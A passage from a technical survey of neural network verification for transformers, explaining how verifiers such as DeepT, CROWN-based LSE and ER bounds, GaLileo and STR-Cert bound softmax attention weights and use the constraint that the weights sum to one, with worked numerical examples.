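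Pursuing this aim changes nothing in the running example. Adding a multiple t of the residual, with t between 0 and 1, to a_1 reduces the coefficient of h_1 by 0.059t but also introduces h_2 and h_3 with coefficients of 0.059t each. The best multiple is zero for every weight, so the total can still be anywhere between 0.85 and 1.20.

For the output, it is better to make the weights add up to exactly one. If the verifier adds t_i r to each weight i, where r is the residual, the new residual is r multiplied by 1 − (t_1 + … + t_n), which is zero at every point when the multiples t_i add up to one. Adding a third of the residual to each of the three weights shrinks the output range from [9.10, 13.45] to [10.66, 11.34].

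At the same time, the interval for each single weight widens slightly, from [0.13, 0.55] to [0.10, 0.56]. A verifier that needs both can also keep the old interval.

The multiples also set the reference point for the value coefficients. Adding t_jr to each weight adds (c_1t_1 + … + c_nt_n)r to the output. If the multiples add up to one, the sum in brackets is a weighted average m of the coefficients. The verifier then in effect uses each coefficient's difference from m, which removes any offset the coefficients share. In the example, equal multiples give m = 11, the best choice for both ends of the output range. Adding the whole residual to the first weight gives m = 10 and a slightly wider range of [10.62, 11.43].

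DeepT propagates zonotopes forward through the network, so it reaches the softmax before the combination of outputs that decides the final margin is known. The same attention weights multiply every entry of the value vectors, and each entry has its own offset. No single set of multiples can be best for every entry, but any set that adds up to one removes the part of each entry that all the keys share.

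The table compares the exact weight intervals with those from two versions of the calculation. In the first row, the verifier computes the denominator's range from its linear enclosures of the exponentials. The lower ends of these enclosures are too low, so it obtains [1.49, 5]. In the second row, it uses the true range, [2, 5].

| Description of the weights | Single weight | Total weight | Output without the constraint | Output with the constraint |
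|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope, denominator in [1.49, 5] | [0.06, 0.67] | 0.79 to 1.41 | [8.38, 15.77] | [10.49, 11.51] |
| Zonotope, denominator in [2, 5] | [0.13, 0.55] | 0.85 to 1.20 | [9.10, 13.45] | [10.66, 11.34] |
| Exact separate intervals | [0.2, 0.5] | 0.6 to 1.5 | [6.6, 16.5] | [10.7, 11.3] |

With the constraint, the exact intervals give a slightly narrower output than either zonotope, but the zonotope keeps track of how the output depends on e_1 and e_3. In the second row, the refined output is 11 − 0.1125e_1 + 0.1125e_3 plus errors of at most 0.12. If a later layer subtracts something else that depends on e_1 and e_3, those terms can cancel, which is impossible when only the interval [10.7, 11.3] is kept.

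### Narrowing the noise symbols

The equation r = 0 also restricts the noise symbols directly. Suppose two weights are

y_1 = 0.55 + 0.2e_1 + 0.1e_2

y_2 = 0.5 − 0.2e_1 + 0.05e_3

Setting their sum to one gives

1.05 + 0.1e_2 + 0.05e_3 = 1

Solving for e_2 gives −0.5 − 0.5e_3. Since e_3 lies between −1 and 1, e_2 must lie in [−1, 0], which is half its original range. This shrinks the interval for y_1 from [0.25, 0.85] to [0.25, 0.75]. Solving for e_3 gives −1 − 2e_2, which ranges over [−3, 1] for e_2 in its original interval, so the equation does not narrow e_3.

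To keep the usual format, the verifier writes e_2 = −0.5 + 0.5e_2′, where e_2′ is a new symbol between −1 and 1, and substitutes this everywhere. This also tightens the bounds on any other quantity that depends on e_2. For example, 0.3 + 0.2e_2 becomes 0.2 + 0.1e_2′, and its range shrinks from [0.1, 0.5] to [0.1, 0.3].

By the same calculation, the equation narrows a symbol only if the size of its coefficient in the total, plus the distance between the total's centre and one, exceeds the combined size of all the other coefficients. For e_2, 0.1 + 0.05 exceeds 0.05, so the condition holds. In the running example, 0.059 + 0.025 is less than 0.118 for each error symbol, so none of them narrows. The condition is harder to meet in long attention rows because no single error is likely to outweigh all the others together.

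The sum-to-one constraint can never narrow the range of a symbol that stands for a real change in the input. Every value of such a symbol between −1 and 1 corresponds to some admissible input, whose true weights sum to one, so a sound method cannot exclude it. Only symbols that stand for approximation errors can lose part of their range. Some of these come from earlier layers and also appear in the keys, queries and values, so narrowing them can affect more than a single attention row.

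Symbols bounded jointly in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm need separate treatment. Rescaling e_2 works because its shortened range is still an interval, whereas cutting off part of a ball along one coordinate leaves a shape that is not a ball, so a multi-norm zonotope cannot represent it by shifting and shrinking the symbol.

Narrowing the symbols' ranges alone can miss nearly all of the constraint's benefit. In the earlier example with e_3 = −e_2, both symbols still cover [−1, 1], so neither range can be narrowed. The gain came from knowing that the two symbols move in opposite directions.

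### What DeepT's results measure

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT certifies average robustness radii 28 times larger than those of the previous state of the art. A robustness radius is the size of the largest perturbation for which the proof still succeeds. They also certified transformers on long sequences against attacks in which an adversary may replace every word with a synonym.

Checking synonym substitutions one sentence at a time quickly becomes impractical, because a sentence of 20 words with two synonyms each has about 3.5 billion variants. DeepT encloses all the variants in one set. On sequences where it often succeeded, enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

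The factor of 28 reflects the whole method, including the multi-norm zonotopes, the new form of the softmax and the treatment of dot products. Measuring the contribution of the sum-to-one constraint would require running the same verifier on the same models with and without the refinement. In the running example, the zonotope had already narrowed the output from [6.6, 16.5] to [9.10, 13.45] before the constraint was applied, which suggests why the factor should not be attributed to the constraint alone.

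The constraint's contribution probably also differs between attention heads. With value coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, the zonotope in the example gives [−0.34, 0.34] with or without the constraint. An average over many models and sentences would mix such heads with heads whose values share a large offset.

### Later zonotope verifiers

DeepT's form of the softmax has been adopted more widely than its use of the constraint. The documentation of boundlab, a Python library for bounding neural network outputs, presents the library's zonotope softmax as DeepT's decomposition and lists subtraction, exponential, sum and reciprocal as the only operations required. It mentions no step that makes the weights sum to one.

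The published boundlab code for zonotopes differs from that description. It subtracts the largest central score from all the scores to prevent numerical overflow, takes the exponentials, adds them up, and multiplies each one by the reciprocal of the sum. DeepT avoids this last multiplication. Because the subtracted number is a constant, an uncertainty common to all the scores does not cancel as it does when the verifier subtracts one score from another. The code returns the products without imposing the sum-to-one constraint on them.

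For polytopes, another kind of enclosing set, boundlab does use DeepT's form. It also computes the range of the denominator from the exact values of the exponentials at the ends of their intervals, and keeps the tighter of the two bounds on each side. The first two rows of the table show the effect of this tightening without the constraint, which is to narrow the output from [8.38, 15.77] to [9.10, 13.45]. Adding the constraint to the looser version instead gives [10.49, 11.51], a larger improvement that the polytope code does not use.

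*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* avoids the reciprocal by writing a softmax output over three classes as σ(−L), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function and L = log(exp(d_1) + exp(d_2)). The terms d_1 and d_2 are the other two scores minus the score of the class in question. The 1 in the denominator of σ corresponds to the remaining term of DeepT's denominator, which always equals one. The paper computes L as d_1 + softplus(d_2 − d_1), where softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)). Both σ and softplus accept any real number, so a loose enclosure cannot cause a division by zero. The paper states that the literature had no sound set-level treatment of softmax, but DeepT had provided one for multi-norm zonotopes in 2021.

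A verifier can also keep the equation r = 0 alongside the zonotope instead of applying it at the softmax and then discarding it. This gives a constrained zonotope, whose noise symbols must satisfy linear equations as well as their usual limits. The verifier can then choose the multiples later, for the specific quantity being bounded. Waiting doesn't help in the running example, because equal multiples were already the best, but it does help when different entries of the value vectors need different zero points.

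According to *Out of the Shadows* (2025), computing exact bounds on a constrained zonotope requires solving two linear programs for each dimension, which limits the use of graphics processors. A transformer would add one equation for every attention row, so a layer with 12 heads and 100 tokens would add 1,200 equations. *Out of the Shadows* avoids the linear programs by approximating the ranges that the constrained noise symbols can still take, much as in the narrowing step above.

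The paper's experiments show the trade-off on networks without attention. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, refining the input sets cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. Each step took longer, so the average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, but the longest run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. The share of problems solved stayed at 99.5%.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies constraints of this kind to transformers using constrained polynomial zonotopes. These can also represent products of noise symbols, so multiplying attention weights by values can preserve their shared dependence on the input. The method first bounds the errors from softmax conservatively, then uses structural constraints to tighten the bounds at selected points. Its synthetic experiments use a two-layer transformer with four tokens and 1,218 parameters,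 far smaller than everyday language models.

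## 2023: convex bounds on the softmax function

Linear bound propagation and DeepT both enclose each step of the softmax between straight lines, although the softmax is curved. Wei and colleagues used curved bounds, which are tighter. A solver can combine these bounds with the sum-to-one constraint because both fit into a convex optimization problem. The bounds apply to attention weights and to a classifier's class probabilities.

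### Convex below, concave above

A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Any local minimum of a linear function over a convex set is also the global minimum. Over a non-convex set, a solver may stop at a local minimum that is higher than the global one. A verifier that reported that value as a lower bound would be unsound.

The set of score vectors paired with the weights they produce is not convex. With two keys, for example, a weight is an S-shaped function of the difference between the scores, and a line between two points on the S leaves the curve. A relaxation therefore has to enclose the set in a convex region. Wei and colleagues bound each weight from below by a convex (upward-bending) function of the scores and from above by a concave (downward-bending) one, and the region between two such functions is always convex. Linear bounds also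 qualify, because a linear function is both convex and concave, but they follow the curve less closely.

### The exponential-reciprocal bounds

Take the first weight and write D for its denominator in DeepT's form of the softmax:

D = 1 + exp(s_2 − s_1) + … + exp(s_n − s_1)

The weight is then a_1 = 1/D. Let [a^L, a^U] be its exact interval over the score box. The denominator D ranges from D_min = 1/a^U to D_max = 1/a^L.

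The exponential-reciprocal (ER) bounds keep a curve wherever it already bends the right way and use a chord only where it does not. For the lower bound, let C be the denominator after replacing every exponential with its chord. C is at least as large as D, so

a_1 ≥ 1/C

This is convex because C is a positive linear function of the scores. The upper bound uses the chord of the reciprocal between D_min and D_max, but leaves D itself untouched:

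a_1 ≤ a^L + (a^U − a^L) × (D_max − D) / (D_max − D_min)

D is a sum of exponentials and appears with a minus sign, so the right-hand side is concave. Wei and colleagues prove that both ER bounds are at least as tight as linear bounds that combine the better choices from Shi and colleagues and from DeepT.

The upper bound improves most. The linear method must keep its tangents nonnegative, which pushes its lower bound on D down to 1 when the score differences vary widely. The resulting upper bound on the weight reaches 1 at one corner of the box. The ER bound uses the true minimum of D and never exceeds a^U.

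### The log-sum-exp bounds

The log-sum-exp (LSE) bounds start from the logarithm of the weight, which is −log D. The function log D is convex in the scores, so −log D already bends the right way for an upper bound. Exponentiating turns it back into a weight, and a chord of the exponential keeps the result concave:

a_1 ≤ a^L + (a^U − a^L) × (log D_max − log D) / (log D_max − log D_min)

This is the ER formula with logarithms in place of the denominators. Both formulas are weighted averages of a^L and a^U. Because the logarithm is concave, the LSE formula puts less weight on a^U, so its bound is never above the ER bound.

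The lower bound is simplest with two keys. Let the score difference s_2 − s_1 lie a fraction t of the way from the bottom to the top of its interval. Then

a_1 ≥ (a^L)^t × (a^U)^(1−t)

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two ends of the weight interval. With two keys, the ER lower bound is the weighted harmonic mean of the same two numbers with the same weights. A harmonic mean never exceeds a geometric mean, which proves that LSE is at least as tight. (Wei and colleagues state this correctly in their theorem, but the last line of the proof in their appendix has the inequality the wrong way round.)

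With more keys, they write the weight in its original form and replace the exponentials in the denominator with chords over the separate score intervals:

a_1 ≥ exp(s_1) / (C_1 + … + C_n)

Here C_k is the chord of exp(s_k) over [ℓ_k, u_k]. A variant called LSE* first subtracts the score s_m whose interval has the highest midpoint:

a_1 ≥ exp(s_1 − s_m) / (sum of the chords of exp(s_k − s_m))

Subtracting s_m makes most of the exponents negative, where the exponential is flatter, so the chords lie closer to the curve. But a difference of two scores has a wider interval than either score alone, which moves the chords farther from the curve.

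Which lower bound is tighter depends on whether one key dominates. Suppose each of three scores can move by 1 in either direction from its midpoint, and both bounds are evaluated at the midpoints. If the midpoints are equal, every weight is 0.333, and the lower bound is 0.216 with LSE and 0.117 with LSE*. If the midpoints are 5, 0 and 0, the first key gets nearly all the attention. For either of the small weights, the LSE bound is 65% of the true value and the LSE* bound is 96%.

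In the same example, the large weight is 0.987. Its lower bound is 0.952 under ER but 0.639 under LSE, so the proved ordering does not extend to all lower bounds. LSE* also gives 0.952, because it coincides with ER for the weight whose score it subtracts. With two keys, the order from loosest to tightest is linear, ER, LSE for both the lower and upper bounds. With three or more, this order still holds for the upper bounds, but for the lower bounds Wei and colleagues prove only that ER is at least as tight as linear. They aim to find a lower bound that is provably stronger than ER for more than two inputs in future work.

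### Two keys with a score difference between −2 and 2

Wei and colleagues plot their bounds for two inputs whose difference lies in [−2, 2]. Over this range, the exact interval for each weight is [0.119, 0.881], and both weights are 0.5 when the difference is zero. The table gives the bounds on a_1 at zero difference, before and after applying a_1 = 1 − a_2 with the same kind of bounds on a_2.

| Bounds at a difference of zero | On their own | With the constraint |
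|---|---|---|
| Linear | [0.206, 0.912] | [0.206, 0.794] |
| ER | [0.210, 0.790] | [0.210, 0.790] |
| LSE | [0.324, 0.665] | [0.335, 0.665] |

The linear upper bound of 0.912 is looser than the constant bound of 0.881, and the sum-to-one constraint removes most of the difference. For LSE, the upper bound on a_2 is 0.665, so a_1 is at least 0.335, slightly more than the 0.324 given by the LSE lower bound on a_1. The constraint can therefore still tighten curved bounds, even with only two keys.

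The constraint does not tighten the ER bounds at a difference of zero, because the upper and lower bounds happen to add up to one there. At a difference of −1, where the true weight is 0.731, the constraint raises the ER lower bound from 0.339 to 0.390.

### The constraint as a separate equation

Each of these formulas bounds one weight at a time, and none contains the sum-to-one constraint. Wei and colleagues include the constraint among their basic conditions, as a linear equation and inequalities on the outputs. Adding linear conditions to a convex problem keeps it convex, so a solver can enforce them exactly.

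They do so when verifying deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of separately trained networks. The programs in their appendix constrain each network's probabilities to sum to one. One of the two quantities they verify is the negative log-likelihood, which is worst when the probability of the correct class is smallest. The other classes do not appear in this objective, so their upper bounds matter only because the total is fixed, as in the two-key example, where the upper bound on a_2 raised the lower bound on a_1.

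In their experiments on attention, Wei and colleagues used CROWN instead of such programs. An attention layer multiplies weights by values that also vary with the input, and they left tight convex bounds on these products to future work. CROWN accepts only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron, so they took planes tangent to the curved bounds at the midpoint of the scores. These planes are sound because a plane tangent to a convex function never rises above it. The method linearises only once, after combining the exponential and the reciprocal, instead of at each step.

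The planes do not preserve the sum-to-one constraint. In the two-key example, the LSE planes allow the two weights to sum to anything from 0.65 to 1.33 at every score difference, and the ER planes allow 0.42 to 1.58. CROWN's format cannot represent an equation between neurons, and Wei and colleagues describe no other step that restores the constraint.

### What the constraint adds in the running example

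The three-key example has scores in [0, ln 2] and value coefficients 10, 11 and 12. Because the value coefficients are fixed, bounding the output is a convex problem. The task is to minimise or maximise the weighted sum over all score vectors in the box and, for each vector, all weights between the bounds at that vector.

| Bounds | Tangent planes, no constraint | Curved, no constraint | Curved, with the constraint |
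|---|---|---|---|
| ER | [9.24, 13.41] | [9.42, 13.21] | [10.73, 11.27] |
| LSE | [10.11, 12.35] | [10.33, 12.15] | [10.75, 11.25] |

Replacing planes with curves narrows the ranges only slightly, while adding the sum-to-one constraint shrinks them by a factor of more than three. Without the constraint, all four upper ends exceed 12, the largest coefficient.

With the constraint, the LSE range matches the exact range to within 0.001 at each end and is narrower than the greedy rule's [10.7, 11.3]. The greedy rule reached 10.7 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first weight can equal 0.5 only if its score is at the top of its interval and the other scores are at the bottom of theirs. At those scores, the LSE lower bound on the third weight is 0.25, which rules out 0.2. The LSE bounds on all three weights refer to the same scores, so the solver cannot combine extremes that need different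 scores.

The close agreement depends on the narrow score intervals. In the two-key example, where the difference between the scores spans 4 instead of 1.39, the bounds remain far from the true weight even with the constraint.

### Mean gaps on synthetic scores

To compare the bounds without a network, Wei and colleagues drew random softmax outputs, converted them to scores and placed a box around each score vector. They generated 100 boxes per setting, drew 1,000 score vectors from each, and measured the average distance between each bound and the true output.

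When scores could move by 1 in either direction, the linear upper bound's mean gap for small weights was at least ten times that of the constant a^U with 16 inputs, and more than 100 times with 128. The ER upper bound was far better, and LSE halved the remaining gap almost regardless of the number of inputs. When scores could move by only 0.2, though, the linear bound improved on the constant.

For lower bounds, the linear version was already reasonable, and ER improved it only slightly. On the small weights, ER's mean gap was at least 2.5 times that of the better of LSE and LSE*. When a weight averaged above about 0.9, as in the three-key example with midpoints 5, 0 and 0, LSE* and ER coincided and there was no gain.

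Tangent planes kept most of the curved bounds' benefit for lower bounds on large weights and upper bounds on small ones. For upper bounds on large weights and lower bounds on small ones, the tangent planes' gap never fell much below 0.3 times that of the constant bound, while the gaps of the best curved bounds became much smaller.

### Scores for uncertain predictions

In the ensemble experiment, Wei and colleagues studied how badly a small change to an image can distort the predicted probabilities. They trained five networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and computed upper bounds on two error measures for 100 test images. The first, negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The second, the Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct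 class and 0 for the rest.

The average negative log-likelihood on unaltered images was 0.105. When every pixel could change by up to 4/256 of its range, the linear softmax bounds certified that the average would stay below 0.726. The ER lower bound gave 0.697 and the LSE* lower bound gave 0.690, both paired with the LSE upper bound because the solver did not converge with the ER upper bound. A standard gradient-based attack reached 0.407, so the true worst case lies between 0.407 and 0.690. The curved bounds closed only about a ninth of the gap between the linear bound and the attack. For the Brier score, the linear bound was 0.417, both curved versions gave 0.403, and the attack reached 0.104.

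On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ER lower bound did better than LSE*. At the same perturbation, the bound on the negative log-likelihood was 3.087 with linear bounds, 3.013 with LSE*, and 2.940 with ER.

The curved bounds were slower, taking about 92 seconds per image instead of 10.9 on MNIST and about 95 instead of 19.5 on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver that they had not adapted to these problems. Treating the five MNIST networks separately cut the time to about 43 seconds. It also raised the LSE* bound from 0.690 to 0.712, because each network could then have a different worst-case image.

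All the ensemble programs include the sum-to-one constraint, whether their softmax bounds are linear or curved. Comparing the programs therefore shows the effect of changing the bounds, but not how much the constraint contributes.

### Certified rates for attention models

The gains were much larger for networks that contain attention. Wei and colleagues trained three such networks on MNIST and tried to certify the first 500 test images with CROWN, changing only the planes used to bound the softmax. They also certified a small transformer on SST-2, where the adversary could alter the word embeddings. The table shows the percentage of inputs certified in some of these tests.

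| Network and perturbation | Weights per attention row | Linear | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_small, 4/256 | 2 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| A_med, 4/256 | 4 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| A_med, 6/256 | 4 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| A_big, 4/256 | 4 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| A_big, 6/256 | 4 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| SST-2, 0.16 | 2 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

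LSE* certified the most images in every MNIST test, but the other methods certified some that it missed. Across all nine combinations of network and perturbation, LSE* certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, while the four methods together certified 2,628. It is sound to run several methods and accept a proof from any of them. On SST-2, the four methods tied at the two smallest perturbations, and the largest gain was 2.2 percentage points.

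These networks are unusual transformers because they compress the whole image or sentence into 16 to 256 numbers, then arrange these as two or four vectors for the attention layer. Each attention row therefore has only two or four weights, even though the SST-2 model takes up to 50 tokens as input. The results provide little evidence about long rows, where the linear upper bound performed worst in the synthetic tests.

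None of the four methods in this comparison enforces the sum-to-one constraint, so the rise from 11.0% to 46.0% comes entirely from better bounds on individual weights. Any further gain from enforcing the constraint in these networks would depend on the offset shared by their value coefficients, which Wei and colleagues did not measure.

### GaLileo: one plane for the whole softmax

In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) also bounded the softmax as a single function of all the scores, but they constructed the planes directly instead of taking tangents to curved bounds. They describe their method as the first linear relaxation for functions of many variables such as the softmax, although Wei and colleagues had published their tangent planes the year before.

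Treating n scores jointly threatens to create too many cases. A weight can be convex, concave or neither along each score, which gives up to 3^n combinations. GaLileo avoids this by using the fact that a weight always rises with its own score and falls with every other. The method works as follows:

1. Reverse the sign of every other score, so that the weight rises with all its inputs.
2. Make the lower plane pass through the corner where the weight is smallest and the upper plane through the corner where it is largest.
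3. Choose the slope for each score separately. Starting from the corner, compare the derivative there with the slope of the chord along the edge of the box, and take the smaller.

With two keys and a score difference in [−2, 2], this gives bounds of [0.329, 0.671] on each weight when the difference is zero. The lower bound is slightly tighter than LSE's, and the upper bound is slightly looser. The lower plane for one weight equals one minus the upper plane for the other, so the sum-to-one constraint cannot tighten either plane. It can still tighten the bound on a weighted sum, because when both value coefficients are positive, CROWN computes the lower bound from the lower planes of both weights, which add up to only 0.66.

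With three keys, the printed formula for the upper plane is not sound. In the running example, it gives the first weight the upper bound

0.5 − 0.240 (ln 2 − s_1) − 0.125 s_2 − 0.125 s_3

At the scores 0, ln 2 and ln 2, the true weight is 0.2, but this expression gives 0.160. At the centre of the box, the true weight is 0.333, but the supposed upper bound is 0.330. The sum-to-one constraint is enough to detect the error without computing any true weight. The three upper planes add up to 0.990 at the centre, while the weights must sum to one, so at least one weight must exceed its supposed bound.

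The general theorem behind the method has the same problem. The function x + y − 0.9xy increases in both variables on the unit square, as the theorem requires. The theorem's lower plane for it is x + y, which equals 2 at the corner (1, 1), where the function equals 1.1. The proof bounds the increase along each variable as if it started from the lowest corner, so it counts part of the increase more than once. Zhang and colleagues give a separate proof for the softmax planes in an appendix, but the numerical counterexample applies directly to those planes.

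Zhang and colleagues tested transformers with 3 to 12 layers on SST and Yelp reviews, using ten sentences per setting. They measured the largest perturbation of a single word that their method could certify and compared it with the result from Shi and colleagues' method. They claim radii up to 3.24 times larger at similar running times, but the largest ratio in their main results is 2.91, for a six-layer model on Yelp. For three-layer models on SST, the ratios lie between 1.00 and 1.09. A zonotope version certified radii between 0.82 and 3.11 times as large as DeepT's.

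If the experiments used the printed formula, some of these radii may not be valid guarantees. Readers cannot check whether the implementation differs from it because the original code is not public, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi noted in 2026 when they compared their own method with GaLileo and the LSE bounds. Zhang and colleagues do not mention the sum-to-one constraint. They aimed to account for dependence among the scores that enter the softmax, and their method still bounds each output weight separately.

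## 2024: replacing one weight by one minus the others in linear bounds

DeepPoly bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons, so it cannot directly use the sum-to-one constraint, which relates neurons in the same layer. Shao and colleagues faced this problem when extending DeepPoly to scene text recognition, the task of reading words in photographs. Their verifier, STR-Cert, tries to prove that the predicted text stays the same when every pixel may change by at most ε. It starts from Wei and colleagues' LSE tangent planes, then rewrites the constraint in a form DeepPoly can use.

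### The substitution

The verifier picks one key k, discards the bounds on its weight, and defines the weight as

a_k = 1 − (the sum of all the other weights)

The other weights keep their bounds. In effect, the verifier inserts a layer after the softmax that copies every weight except a_k and recomputes a_k as one minus the sum of the others. This layer is linear, so DeepPoly represents it without error. The step is sound because the true weights already sum to one, so the extra layer never changes the network's output.

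The cost is the interval for a_k. Let a_i^L and a_i^U be the ends of the weight interval for key i. The other intervals then imply that a_k lies in

[1 − Σ_{i≠k} a_i^U, 1 − Σ_{i≠k} a_i^L]

The width of this implied interval is the sum of the widths of all the other weight intervals. Shao and colleagues choose the k with the widest interval, since leaving out the largest width minimizes the sum.

The substitution loses nothing if the implied interval lies inside the old one:

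1 − Σ_{i≠k} a_i^U ≥ a_k^L and 1 − Σ_{i≠k} a_i^L ≤ a_k^U

Loose bounds can meet this condition. If the first weight has the interval [0, 0.7] and the other two have [0.2, 0.5], replacing the first weight by one minus the others gives the tighter interval [0, 0.6]. Exact intervals over a score box meet the condition only when the row has two keys, or when key k has the only score that can vary. In the running example, each weight lies in [0.2, 0.5], and replacing one gives the wider interval [0, 0.6].

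With longer rows, the implied interval can even include negative values. With four keys whose scores lie in [0, ln 2], each weight lies in [0.143, 0.4], but the implied interval is [−0.2, 0.571]. The extra width matters when the verifier later multiplies the weight by an uncertain value, because it uses the intervals of both factors to build linear bounds on the product. The largest error of such a bound is the product of the two widths, so doubling the width of the weight interval doubles that error. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the old interval for the multiplication, which is sound because the true weight still lies in it.

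### Three substitutions in the running example

With value coefficients 10, 11 and 12, replacing key 3 turns the output into

10a_1 + 11a_2 + 12(1 − a_1 − a_2) = 12 − 2a_1 − a_2

If the two remaining weights vary independently in [0.2, 0.5], the output lies in [10.5, 11.4]. Replacing key 1 gives 10 + a_2 + 2a_3, and replacing key 2 gives 11 − a_1 + a_3. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the LSE tangent planes that STR-Cert uses, instead of constant weight intervals.

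| Replaced weight | Output from weight intervals | Output from LSE tangent planes |
|---|---|---|
| None | [6.6, 16.5] | [10.11, 12.35] |
| Key 1 | [10.6, 11.5] | [10.72, 11.33] |
| Key 2 | [10.7, 11.3] | [10.72, 11.28] |
| Key 3 | [10.5, 11.4] | [10.67, 11.28] |

Replacing any one of the weights removes most of the excess width because it cancels the coefficients' shared offset. Replacing key 2's weight works best in both columns, and with weight intervals it matches the greedy bound.

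After replacing key 3, the verifier reaches its minimum of 10.5 by setting a_1 and a_2 to 0.5, which leaves 0 for a_3, although a_3 can never fall below 0.2. After replacing key 2, the minimum has a_1 = 0.5 and a_3 = 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for a_2. That value is inside the interval the verifier discarded for a_2, so discarding the interval did not loosen the bound.

The tangent planes do slightly better than [10.7, 11.3] because they tie both remaining weights to the same scores.

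### Why the best choice of k reaches the optimum

For any fixed value coefficients, some choice of k gives the best lower bound obtainable from the weight intervals and the sum-to-one constraint. Shao and colleagues do not argue this, but it follows from linear programming duality.

Replacing key k amounts to measuring the value coefficients from the zero point m = c_k. For any zero point m, a verifier that treats the weights as independent puts those with c_j above m at their lower ends and those with c_j below m at their upper ends. The resulting lower bound is

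g(m) = m + Σ_{c_j>m} (c_j − m) a_j^L + Σ_{c_j<m} (c_j − m) a_j^U

The number m is the multiplier of the sum-to-one constraint. At m = c_k, the term for key k disappears, so the bound does not depend on that key's interval, just as in the substitution.

Between two neighbouring coefficients, g is a straight line with slope

1 − Σ_{c_j>m} a_j^L − Σ_{c_j<m} a_j^U

The slope is one minus the sum of the lower ends when m is below all the coefficients, and one minus the sum of the upper ends when m is above them all. If the intervals contain any weights that sum to one, the first slope cannot be negative and the second cannot be positive. The slope falls by the width of a key's interval as m passes that key's coefficient c_j, so the function reaches its maximum at one of the coefficients. In the example, the slopes are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, and g equals 10.6, 10.7 and 10.5 at m = 10, 11 and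 12.

To show that this maximum equals the minimum of the linear program, let c_k be the coefficient where g peaks. We set every weight with a smaller coefficient to its upper end and every weight with a larger one to its lower end, then give the remainder to key k. Keys with equal coefficients can share the remainder. The slope just before c_k is not negative, so the remainder is at least a_k^L. The slope just after c_k is not positive, so the remainder is at most a_k^U. The assignment therefore satisfies every condition, and its weighted sum equals g(c_k). Since no sound lower bound can exceed a value that an allowed assignment attains, g(c_k) is the minimum. Exchanging the upper and lower ends proves the same result for the maximum.

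The key to replace is therefore the one the greedy rule leaves partly filled. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the same rule outside attention, to find the worst expected value of a decision when the probabilities of its outcomes are known only to within intervals. The rule sets every probability to a limit of its interval except one, which takes the remainder.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025) prove a more general result for neural network verification. They minimise a linear function over a box subject to one linear inequality, and show that the best multiplier lies at a breakpoint of a concave, piecewise linear function. Finding it takes time proportional to n log n for n variables. They also show that this procedure is equivalent to the greedy rule. Their multiplier cannot be negative because they start from an inequality, whereas the multiplier of an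 equation can have either sign.

The multiplier also measures how much each interval affects the minimum, as Ataei does with the sensitivities of the greedy certificate. In the example, raising the upper end of a_1 from 0.5 to 0.51 moves 0.01 of attention from a key with value 11 to one with value 10, so the minimum falls by 0.01. Slightly widening the interval for a_2 doesn't change the minimum, because a_2 is strictly between its ends.

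### What the widest-interval rule misses

The rule in STR-Cert uses only the widths of the weight intervals, but the best k also depends on the value coefficients. In the running example, all three widths are equal, so the rule cannot distinguish the k that gives [10.7, 11.3] from the two that give looser results.

The rule can also pick the wrong key when one interval is clearly the widest. If a looser bound allows the third weight to reach 0.55, the rule replaces key 3 and gives [10.5, 11.4], whereas replacing key 2 gives the tighter [10.7, 11.35].

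Replacing the wrong weight can make the bounds looser than ignoring the constraint would. With coefficients −1, 0 and 1, independent weights in [0.2, 0.5] give [−0.3, 0.3]. Replacing a_3 with 1 − a_1 − a_2 gives 1 − 2a_1 − a_2, which ranges over [−0.5, 0.4]. A verifier can avoid this by computing the bounds with and without the substitution and keeping the tighter one at each end.

The choice of which weight to replace still matters in long rows. For a row of 81 keys with scores in [0, ln 2] and coefficients spaced evenly from 10 to 12, bounding each weight independently gives an output interval of [5.53, 21.73]. Replacing the weight of the key with coefficient 12 gives [10.02, 11.50], and replacing the middle key's weight gives [10.63, 11.37]. The optimal interval is [10.67, 11.33], which requires replacing a different key's weight for each end.

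The verifier can make these choices during a backward pass. When it substitutes back to the softmax, it already has the coefficient of every weight in the quantity it is bounding, so it can choose m for that quantity, with different values for the lower and upper bounds. The widest-interval rule doesn't need these coefficients, so a verifier can apply it as soon as it has bounded the softmax, but it must then use the same k for every later quantity.

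Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already used multipliers to add constraints to bound propagation in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. Their method, GCP-CROWN, accepts linear constraints between neurons in any layers of a ReLU network, whose nonlinear units replace negative numbers with zero. Any nonnegative multipliers give a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust them to tighten the result without solving a linear program exactly. An equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, and the difference between their multipliers can take either sign, as m must be able to. The same principle applies to softmax, although GCP-CROWN does not cover it.

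The proof that the best m equals some c_k assumes constant weight intervals. With tangent planes, the combined coefficient of a score can change sign while m lies between two value coefficients, so the best m may also lie between them. If the coefficients in the running example are 10, 10.95 and 12, the best m for the lower end with LSE planes is about 10.37, but it improves on the best single replacement by less than 0.001.

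### The ablation

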